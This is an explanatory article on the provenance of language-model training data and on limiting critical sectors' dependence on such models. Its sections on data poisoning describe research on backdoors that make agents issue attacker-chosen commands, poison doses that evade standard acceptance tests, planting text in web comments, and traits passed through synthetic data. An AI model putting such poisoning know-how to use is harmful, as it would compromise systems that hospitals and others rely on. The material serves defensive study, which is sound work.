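# Verifying the training data of language models and limiting dependence on them in critical sectors

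## What data provenance and dependence on language models mean

A language model is a computer program that continues text, such as a question, a set of patient notes or half a contract, by computing which words are likely to come next. It can do this because a developer has first fitted it to an enormous body of writing, its training data. *Data provenance* is the record of where each piece of that writing came from and what anyone did to it before training. Hospitals and other essential institutions now use language models in daily work, often with no way of learning what the training data contained. This creates two connected problems. The first is how anyone can know where the data came from and whether it was sound. The second is how far a hospital, bank, court, power company or army should depend on a model when that information is partial or missing.

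### How a developer trains a model

A language model handles text as *tokens*, numbered fragments that are often a word or part of a word. The model consists of *weights*, a very long list of numbers used to calculate the probability of each possible next token from the tokens so far. To train the model, the developer runs text through it, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*.

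Most developers keep much of this process private, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with their training data, code and 380 checkpoints. The largest has about 379 billion weights, stored in a 758-gigabyte file. Each stage of its training started from the checkpoint left by the previous stage.

| Stage | What enters | Amount, largest model | Who shapes it |
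|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature, many languages, synthetic text | 15.1 trillion tokens | Web authors write much of it; the developer selects and filters |
| Mid-training | More carefully chosen text: long documents, worked reasoning, instructions, records of software agents at work | About 1.9 trillion tokens | The developer |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, simulated settings and scores | Five subject areas | The developer, who builds the tasks and the scoring |
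| Fine-tuning | Demonstrations of good answers | 330 billion tokens | The developer and outside makers of datasets |

Unlike the other stages, reinforcement learning does not show the model a right answer. The model attempts a task in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), with a search engine, or in conversation with a simulated user. An automatic checker scores the outcome, and the developer updates the weights to favour whatever scored well. A mistake in the scoring rule therefore does the same sort of damage as a mistake in a training text. Other developers order and name the stages differently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, though the amount of data typically shrinks from one stage to the next.

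Developers have more control over training data as the amount shrinks. FineWeb, a single collection of filtered web text, contains about 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes, according to *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of provenance research by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026). Nobody can read that much text. Anyone who can edit a web page can in principle plant something there for a model to pick up, which is called data poisoning. Synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, gives the developer more control over content, and the K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining. But the model that wrote it had training data of its own, and Hohensinner and colleagues warn that if its maker keeps that data secret, this adds a second layer of uncertainty about sources.

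Customers, at the end of this chain, can also supply training data. Some providers let them fine-tune a model on their own documents. Asking a model a question does not change its weights, but the provider may keep the question and train a later model on it.

A trained model's weights carry no labels linking them to the training text, so nobody can read a list of sources from them. The K2 Team's released training data is 21.6 terabytes, about 28 times the size of its largest model's weights, so the weights cannot hold a verbatim copy of all of it, though researchers have extracted some training passages from models, including personal information. Unless someone recorded the sources at the time of training, an outsider has to infer them from how the model behaves.

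### Provenance, quality and permission

Hohensinner and colleagues adopt a definition of provenance as "a record that describes the origins and processing of data". Provenance is separate from data quality, which is whether the data is accurate, safe and fit for the purpose. It is also separate from legal permission, which depends on whether a licence or the law allows the developer to train on the data.

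Knowing where training data came from does not establish that it is accurate or that the developer had the right to use it. Suppose a developer licenses a publisher's archive of medical articles and logs every file. The provenance is complete and the use is permitted, but some of the articles recommend doses that later trials overturned, and the log does not mark them. A second developer copies this year's prescribing manual from behind a paywall without permission. Its text is accurate and its origin is known. A third finds a correct explanation of a drug in an anonymous forum post, but cannot establish who wrote it or on what terms it may be used. A cryptographic signature would not identify the outdated doses in the first archive, because it can show only who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since.

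Real datasets are messier than this because their records contain mistakes. Zewe, in *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, reports on an audit by Robert Mahari, Shayne Longpre and colleagues of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly the kind used for fine-tuning. Researchers, universities and companies make such datasets, and crowdsourced platforms then combine them into larger collections, losing information in the process. More than 70 per cent of the datasets lacked some licensing information, and about half had information that contained errors. The auditors traced the datasets back to their originals and cut the share with unspecified licences to around 30 per cent. The licences they recovered were often stricter than the ones displayed, so the poor records had hidden restrictions on how the data could be used.

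The same audit suggests that data of known origin may still be unsuitable for its intended use. Nearly all the dataset creators worked in the global north. Mahari gives the example of a Turkish dataset written mainly by people in the United States and China. Even if perfectly documented, it might contain nothing of cultural significance to Turkish speakers. Making a web dataset public lets auditors find similar problems but does not prevent them. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites an audit of one public dataset, C4, that found text from unexpected sources, questions from tests used to score models, and a filter that disproportionately removed text associated with minorities.

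### What makes a sector critical

Governments mostly define critical sectors by what would happen if they stopped working. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) protects services crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety or the environment, in sectors such as energy, banking, drinking water and health. Since 2001, American law has covered systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA, the federal agency that coordinates protection of the American sectors, lists sixteen of them in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, including health care, financial services, energy and the defence industrial base.

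Neither approach quite fits the use of language models. The European directive exempts public bodies that work in defence or law enforcement, and its definition of a public body excludes the judiciary. But jailing the wrong person is as serious a failure as a power outage. A wider definition counts as critical any sector whose failure threatens life, public safety, the economy or basic rights, which includes courts and armed forces.

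The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in American thinking from protecting individual assets to keeping a function going when an asset fails, for instance by building in spares. The European Union likewise tells its member states to consider whether alternatives exist when they judge how serious a disruption would be. By that reasoning, how critical a language model is to a hospital depends largely on whether the wards can work without it.

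### Two kinds of dependence

*Decision dependence* is reliance on a model's output when deciding a case, while *supplier dependence* is reliance on the provider's continued service in order to keep operating. A hospital could have both if it used one language model to draft diagnoses, which doctors confirm or change, and to run its patient records, finding and summarising whatever staff ask for. If doctors came to accept the drafts without much thought, a wrong draft could lead to the wrong treatment. If the provider's service went down, or the provider withdrew the model or doubled its price, staff could be unable to find out what a patient is allergic to, even if the model's answers had always been right.

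An organization can rely too heavily on a model's output without depending on its provider to keep the service running. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines is much less vulnerable to an outage at the provider, but its doctors may still trust bad drafts. The two kinds of dependence also need different remedies. Having a second doctor review each diagnosis doesn't help when the records won't open, and a backup supplier's model may well make the same medical error as the first.

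Duke University Health System in North Carolina has built a system similar to the imagined one. Called Scout, it uses a language model to search and summarise patient records, and links each claim to the note or test result behind it. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over eleven months. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but decision dependence can still develop, because a doctor who reads a summary instead of the chart will not see what the summary left out.

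Duke wrote and operates Scout itself, but Scout's costs depend on outside suppliers. Yeh and colleagues estimate those costs from the prices that Microsoft's Azure service charges for OpenAI's models. Token prices for the models fell by more than 70 per cent after Scout's first deployment, but Duke does not set them.

A provider can also change the model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test of identifying prime numbers in which scores differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone out of service, so nobody can repeat the comparison. Today, a hospital that tests a model in spring may be using a different one under the same name by summer. Dependence on the supplier therefore weakens the hospital's evidence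 about the decisions it relies on the model to make. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) lists poor control of model updates among the risks of hospital AI, alongside lock-in to a single vendor.

### Three levels of access

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer shares. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes six grades of release, but three are enough for most purposes.

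At the lowest level, *interface only*, the customer sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) places GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at this level. The customer can try as many inputs as it can afford and study the answers. It also has its own logs and instructions, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes of businesses that deploy someone else's model, but it has neither the weights nor the training data. Hidden instructions, filters or a web search may have shaped any given answer. A doctor using a model for diagnosis would want to know how confident it is. The usual way to estimate this is to read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, but few interfaces reveal them in full. Asking the model for a percentage is a poor substitute, since Michaelov and colleagues find no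 guaranteed relation between the percentage it writes and the probability it computed.

*Open weights* solve that problem. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model, keep a copy that never changes, read the full set of probabilities and examine the internal calculations. Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM have open weights. The training data usually stays private, however. OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-OSS models but described the data in one line, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes: "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

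At the third level, *open training data*, the developer also publishes the data and code. Outsiders can then search the text, check whether test questions leaked into it and, with enough money, repeat parts of the training. For the Swiss model family Apertus, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) sets the standard that outsiders can retrace every stage from what the developers released.

Islam and Zaman scored the public documents of 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 requirements on average, and the 14 with open data or reproducible training met 16.07. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method, because publishing data and code both puts a release in the second group and earns it points. Still, the open-weight releases disclosed little, and none of them adequately broke down its data by subject. Among developers more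 broadly, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque topics. The index added companies and questions in 2025, so the fall may overstate any change in behaviour.

Even when a developer publishes its training data, outsiders cannot be sure that it used that data and nothing else. Computers round their arithmetic, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so even an honest repeat of the training produces slightly different weights. Donaghy and colleagues argue that these differences could hide undisclosed additions to the data. A developer can also show an auditor data that it will not publish, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as very limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

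### Why unknown data should limit dependence

If the training data were open, staff at the hospital that uses a model to draft diagnoses could check whether the medical exam questions on which the model scored well were in the training text. They could also see how old the medical material was and whether it covered the illnesses and populations they treat. Islam and Zaman review research which found that the age, composition and filtering of pretraining data change a model's performance, and that some of these effects survive fine-tuning. An institution that cannot learn any of this has less reason to rely on the model. It can compensate by running its own tests, rely on the model less, or accept the risk.

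Duke did some testing of Scout and took some steps to limit how much depends on its being right. Before general release, Duke ran a randomised trial across seven specialties, in which staff using Scout finished tasks 37.6 per cent faster with no meaningful loss of accuracy. A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabrications. That is a good result, but the sample was small. Even if those claims were typical, finding none in 187 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6 per cent, and tests cover only the cases that testers thought to include. Duke also kept Scout away from diagnosis and gave doctors a link to check each claim. Accepting the remaining risk can be reasonable where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, but this is seldom true of errors in diagnosis.

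Knowing a model's training data does not show that the model performs well. The K2 Team released its data and code, but *K2-Horizon* names expert-level scientific reasoning as the largest model's main gap. Michaelov and colleagues, who favour open models, say that openness cannot guarantee that a model performs well on the inputs it receives, or that anyone has chosen relevant tests. A hospital with a complete list of the training documents would still have to check whether the model's diagnoses were right.

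## How bad training data damages a model

Training text can damage a model whether or not anyone intends it to. An attacker may plant documents that make the model behave badly in response to a trigger, or a website may repeat a medical error in good faith. Text written by another model may pass on that model's tendencies, and if developers train successive models on such text, the later models may lose the rarer features of human writing. A provenance record would help in each case, though more in some than in others, and the information it would need to include would differ.

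### Counting poisoned documents

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Earlier researchers measured the poison needed to create one as a share of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. If an attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the text, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens requires 10 billion poisoned tokens.

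*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest got 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data. Their backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger, which is fairly mild sabotage but easy to measure.

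The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the normal training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion. A possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

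Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mix of clean examples, which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and poisoned examples, which taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own files therefore shouldn't rely on a large number of clean files to offset a few poisoned ones.

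Two large gaps separate these experiments from a commercial product. The biggest model tested had 13 billion weights, while the largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

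### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did take their models through the later stages. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, the collection of filtered web text, and poisoned 0.1 per cent of it, or 100 million tokens. They then used only clean data for fine-tuning on good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Each resulting model was an *agent*, a model that issues commands to a computer, and the backdoor was meant to make it issue a command the attacker had chosen.

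The team compared two triggers. A rare string works only if the attacker can get the agent to read it, for instance on a web page. An ordinary string, in this case a kind of file path that naturally occurs on the target's computers, can appear in the victim's own request, so the attacker does not have to plant it. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded after all the training.

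| Model weights | Ordinary trigger, within 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, within 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The figure of 92.7 per cent counts a request as a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for a product with thousands of users. For one employee making one request, the single-attempt figures are the relevant ones, and 50.9 per cent is bad enough. All of these figures are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. The middle-sized model averaged 51.9 per cent, but its runs ranged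 from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

Ordinary tests did not detect the poisoning, so a hospital that ran a standard acceptance test would have approved the poisoned models. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the unpoisoned model. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

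The team also tried much smaller amounts of poison with the rare trigger. At 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the backdoor still worked on 1.4 per cent of requests within 32 attempts. This figure is imprecise, because it comes from a single training run and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 per cent. The rate was zero on the same tasks without the trigger.

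These results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more, because every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so the two changed together. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 15 billion tokens, which a lone attacker could hardly place. If a fixed number is enough, as Souly and colleagues found for simpler backdoors, half a million tokens might do. Neither team trained a model at anywhere near K2-Horizon's scale. Hu and colleagues also planted only a fixed command, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant something more adaptable, such as a habit of writing subtly insecure code.

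### Whether planted text reaches the training data

Both experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but a document planted on the web gets there only if a crawler collects it and it passes several filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that text planted in public comment sections would reach the training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets use, and then simulated the remaining steps on their own machines to avoid polluting real sites.

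They detected comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9 per cent survived conversion into plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters for language, quality and so on. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into a training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The comparison with Souly's 250 documents is shaky, though, because the same number of pages would contain far less poisoned text. Graf's inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The estimate also relies on one developer's published filters, and other developers' may be stricter or looser.

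The team then trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. Poison making up 0.1 per cent of the tokens raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but clean fine-tuning cut the effect to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. The larger models therefore lost more of the poison's effect in later training, whereas in the experiments by Hu and colleagues the larger models kept more. Differences in model size and training recipe may explain some of this contrast. The planted behaviours also differed. Training on ordinary conversation may well weaken a general preference for one company, but such conversation never contains a trigger that nobody else uses.

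A provenance record that listed only web addresses would have done little against planted comments, since a stranger might have posted the comment on a respectable newspaper's site. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing each page with earlier copies of itself. All three require the developer to keep more than an address. A detailed record also helps after an attack is discovered, because the developer can look for other text from the same source and work out which checkpoints were trained on it.

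### False statements about medicine

Bad data can do harm without any trigger. In a *Nature Medicine* study from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training data with medical misinformation, equivalent to one million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

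The increase is modest, and the prompts were designed to bring out errors. But the errors concerned ordinary medical subjects, so a patient could run into them by accident. A model also learns from a deliberate lie in the same way as from an honest mistake. Outdated advice that thousands of web pages still repeat could therefore do similar damage without an attacker, and it would probably make up far more than one training token in 100,000.

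Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch the errors. Their method picks out the medical claims in a model's answer and flags those without support in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations between things such as drugs, diseases and symptoms. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

Hospitals can use this approach on a model they reach only through an interface, because it needs no access to the training data or the weights. It also works regardless of how the error got in. However, it missed about 8 per cent of the harmful passages, and new findings may be missing from the graph. It also depends on a structured database of accepted facts, which a court assessing whether a witness is credible does not have.

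A provenance record could have shown how much of the medical text came from reviewed journals, how much came from unmoderated sites, and when each piece was published. A developer could then have favoured the better sources or left out superseded guidelines, though the record could not have shown which individual claims were false.

Clean training data would not protect a hospital from every threat. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on the clinical oversight of these models, points out that tools which look up documents can pick up hostile instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note. It argues that this is often a more pressing risk for such tools than poisoned training data. Its remedies include checking the origin of whatever the tool retrieves.

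### Traits that pass through synthetic data

In the cases so far, a careful enough reader could in principle have found something wrong in the text, but probably not in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. When they fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining lists, it often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

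Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for owls by training on numbers the teacher generated, when both start from the same base model. Each of a model's weights affects many behaviours, so instructing the teacher to love owls also slightly changes which numbers it is likely to generate. Training the student to reproduce those numbers shifts its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a student with different starting weights, learning to produce the same numbers would have different side effects.

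*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. One teacher counted letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions scored 16.8 percentage points above the base model's roughly 27 per cent. In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned only the attention weights, one part of the network, in a new teacher and its student, and that student reached 59.8 per cent. A student from a different model family gained nothing, scoring 9.5 per cent against 9.3 for a control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models.

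A shared origin between teacher and student seems to make the effect far stronger and more reliable, but does not seem strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials, mostly on very small models of about 160 million weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of student runs ended up with a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent did, by a median of 0.8 points.

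Researchers also disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, and usually faded when the student's instructions differed from those it had seen in training. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched, but in only 12.9 per cent when they were removed, not far above the 8.9 per cent it had started from.

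Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They too found a large gap between the methods. After training on the same 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, while a student with all its weights fine-tuned did so only 3 per cent of the time. But they found that full fine-tuning can pick up the trait given far more data, and Tang and colleagues saw this happen in a small model as well. Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too dismissive. Small add-ons are a standard way to adapt a model with limited computing resources, and Feng and colleagues found that other common settings that hold a model close to its starting point also strengthen the effect.

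Reading the data would be a poor defence, because the signal can lie partly in how often each number appears across thousands of lines, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with any single line. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. The random lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect for four traits across three small models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another model family.

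A provenance record could help by naming the model that wrote the data, the base model it came from and the instructions it was given. A developer could then see when the teacher and student come from the same base model and choose an unrelated teacher. The record still wouldn't show which traits the teacher had. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how each teacher's training documents had expressed the preference. A thorough record would therefore also have to cover the teacher's own training data.

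### Training on synthetic text again and again

Concerns about synthetic data predate research on subliminal learning. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human writing, had it produce text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The later models got steadily worse. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the output barely resembled the original writing. The researchers called this decline *model collapse*.

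When models are trained on text generated by earlier models, sampling explains much of the damage. Suppose a rare disease appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 5,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 per cent. In that case, the successor learns nothing about the disease and cannot pass it on. Each generation inherits earlier losses and adds more, along with errors of its own.

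The main reply to concerns about model collapse is that real developers don't throw away their human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared two ways of training each generation, either replacing the old data with new synthetic text or adding the synthetic text to it. Replacing the data led to collapse, but the error levelled off when the data accumulated. For a simple statistical model, the paper proved that the error stays below a fixed ceiling however many generations follow. In Shumailov's own experiments, keeping a tenth of the original data also made the decline much milder.

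This reply has largely answered the prediction that models must degenerate as synthetic text spreads, but some error can remain even when it has a ceiling. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), argued from a simplified mathematical setting that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a growing dataset from improving a model. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) then counted eight different definitions of model collapse in the literature, so some of the disagreement came from people measuring different things. It is still unclear how much a realistic mixture of real and synthetic data lowers quality, particularly on rare material. Developers have evidently not been deterred, as the K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens show. But a hospital would have a serious problem if its model handled common illnesses well and had lost the rare ones, and an average test score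 could easily hide this.

Provenance matters more for damage from model-generated text than for any other kind, because the remedy is to keep human text and developers must know which text that is. They can seldom tell from a fluent paragraph whether a person wrote it. A record made when the text is collected, with dates and the name of any model involved, would settle most cases. It may already be too late to make such records for unlabelled web pages.

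### Why a developer needs both origin and inspection

Content inspection has to be almost perfect to stop poisoning. A filter that caught 90 per cent of the 2,500 poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' smallest dose would leave 250, which was enough for Souly's simpler backdoor. Poisoned documents also need not look suspicious. In Hu's experiments, ordinary prose was far more effective than text laid out like a conversation with an agent, which a filter could recognise by its format. With the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the prose was 92.7 per cent effective and the conversation format 3.2 per cent.

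Some developers rewrite training data with another model to improve its quality, which can make an inspector's job harder. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Those claims then appear in clean new prose from a model the developer trusts. Unless the record links each rewritten passage to its original, an inspector cannot trace a false claim to its source, such as an anonymous comment.

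Data from a reputable source can also be unsafe. Reputable sites carry comments from strangers, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers could edit Wikipedia or buy expired web addresses that published datasets still pointed to. A list of sources would still look correct after such a purchase. With subliminal learning, a developer's own earlier model may be the riskiest teacher because it is the most likely to share a base model with the student. A training record covers only the steps that the developer declared, so finding undeclared steps requires other methods.

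Inspecting documents and recording their sources are most useful together. An inspector who finds one bad document can use the record to find others from the same source, and can look harder at sources the record shows to be weak. But Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data, and they regard controls on the finished agent as the more practical defence: running it in a sealed-off environment, giving it as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to confirm risky commands. These controls would not correct a wrong dose in a summary, but they limit what a backdoor can do even if the developer never discovers it.

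## How the origin of training data is recorded

If a developer trains a model on a hospital's web page about dosing a blood thinner, a complete provenance record would let someone trace the training data back to the hospital, the date and the exact text. Every step of preparing the data discards some of this information, so the developer has to record it at the time.

### One page on its way into a model

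A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, first fetches the page. The developer should store the address, the date, the raw file and any licence or terms on the site. The developer needs the raw file because a hospital, for example, may later revise a dose on its page, and the address will then lead to different text. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that sources change in this way and that earlier versions may become inaccessible.

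Software then removes the menus and adverts from the web page and keeps the plain text. The article and its comments may end up in one block, so the record should mark which passages were comments.

Next, filters score the text for language and quality and drop whatever scores too low. The developer should keep the scores, the filter's version and a list of what it removed. Without the rejected text, nobody can check whether a filter removed too much writing by or about a minority, as one did in the C4 dataset.

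Deduplication removes repeated text, so if the hospital's page also appears on forty other sites, the one copy the developer keeps may come from an advertising site. If the record lists only that site's address, a developer who later learns that the hospital has withdrawn its advice will search for the hospital's address and find nothing. The record should therefore list the address of every copy.

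The developer then mixes the sources, perhaps using medical text three times and forum text once, and should record those proportions. Finally, the training software turns the text into tokens, shuffles them and feeds them to the model. A log of the order shows which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on the page and which were saved after. This log is the last record of the text's origin, because the weights contain no link back to the text.

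A single company can keep a log of where its training data came from. That record is more likely to be lost when people merge datasets and publish the result under a new name. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that large collections seldom list their original sources and usually just cite the papers behind each dataset. Volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers by hand to recover the sources.

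### What the audits found

That work was part of the audit Zewe reported on, which covered 1,858 datasets from 44 widely used collections. For each dataset, the auditors gathered every licence reported in a paper or on the sites that host or list datasets. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's own authors had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They classed each licence by whether it allowed commercial use, whether it required credit, and whether it required adapted versions to keep the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest. They also noted the data's source and creator, since company lawyers often want to know more than the licence.

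The table compares their findings with the labels on three sites, as percentages of all 1,858 datasets.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence shown | 72 | 69 | 70 |
| Label more permissive than the auditors' finding | 29 | 27 | 16 |

The two rows of the table overlap, because the second also counts a blank label as too permissive if the real licence was restrictive. The auditors' counts for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, separate blank labels from wrong ones. They judged 432 datasets to be for non-commercial or academic use only. Hugging Face showed no licence for 217 of these and a licence allowing commercial use for 122. A company that trusted the labels would therefore have wrongly believed it could use more than a quarter of the restricted datasets commercially. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often confused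 the licence for the code with the licence for the data.

These figures describe 2023 and depend on some debatable judgements. For instance, the auditors treated text generated by OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competing models, but those terms may not bind someone who merely downloads the text from a third party.

The same group later extended the audit to 3,916 datasets of text, speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), and also checked the terms of each dataset's sources. They found that dataset licences restricted only 21 per cent of the text, measured in tokens, to non-commercial or academic use. But 99.8 per cent of the text came from datasets with at least one source that carried such a restriction, often because a commercial model had generated some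 of the content. For 79 per cent of the text, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with its sources' terms.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which at least 1,656 applications use, has a permissive licence and 21 named training datasets. Nine of those datasets have no declared licence, and three have licences that require anything derived from the data to keep the same terms.

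Where every link from dataset to application had a licence, developers kept permissive terms throughout in 95.1 per cent of cases. They kept each category of stricter terms in no more than 7 per cent, usually replacing them with permissive ones.

The figure of 62.3 per cent is a share of chains, and one popular dataset can appear in thousands of them, so it doesn't mean that most datasets lack a licence. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on data without one. Clarifying the rights to a few dozen popular datasets might therefore resolve many of these cases. The sample covers only the 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face that name their training data, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

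Even a correct label may not be enough, because permissive licences usually require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found the full text in only 3.5 per cent of permissively labelled datasets. Both the text and a notice were present in 2.3 per cent of the datasets, compared with 74.2 per cent of the applications that used them. The contrast suggests that dataset publishers have not formed the habit of including them, while programmers have long kept a licence file next to their code.

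People lose licence information even though they have a legal reason to preserve it. They probably lose details that nobody could sue over, such as which filter a developer used, more often.

### Four ways to write the record down

Several groups have designed standard records, which differ mainly in whether they describe a dataset, a whole piece of software or a single file.

| Format | Main fields | Who fills it in | Adoption |
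|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and similar documents | Purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution, upkeep | The dataset's creators, by hand | Familiar in research, but patchy |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, history, dates, rights, privacy, intended use | The dataset's supplier or the company's own data staff | Tested at IBM; a formal standard is in draft |
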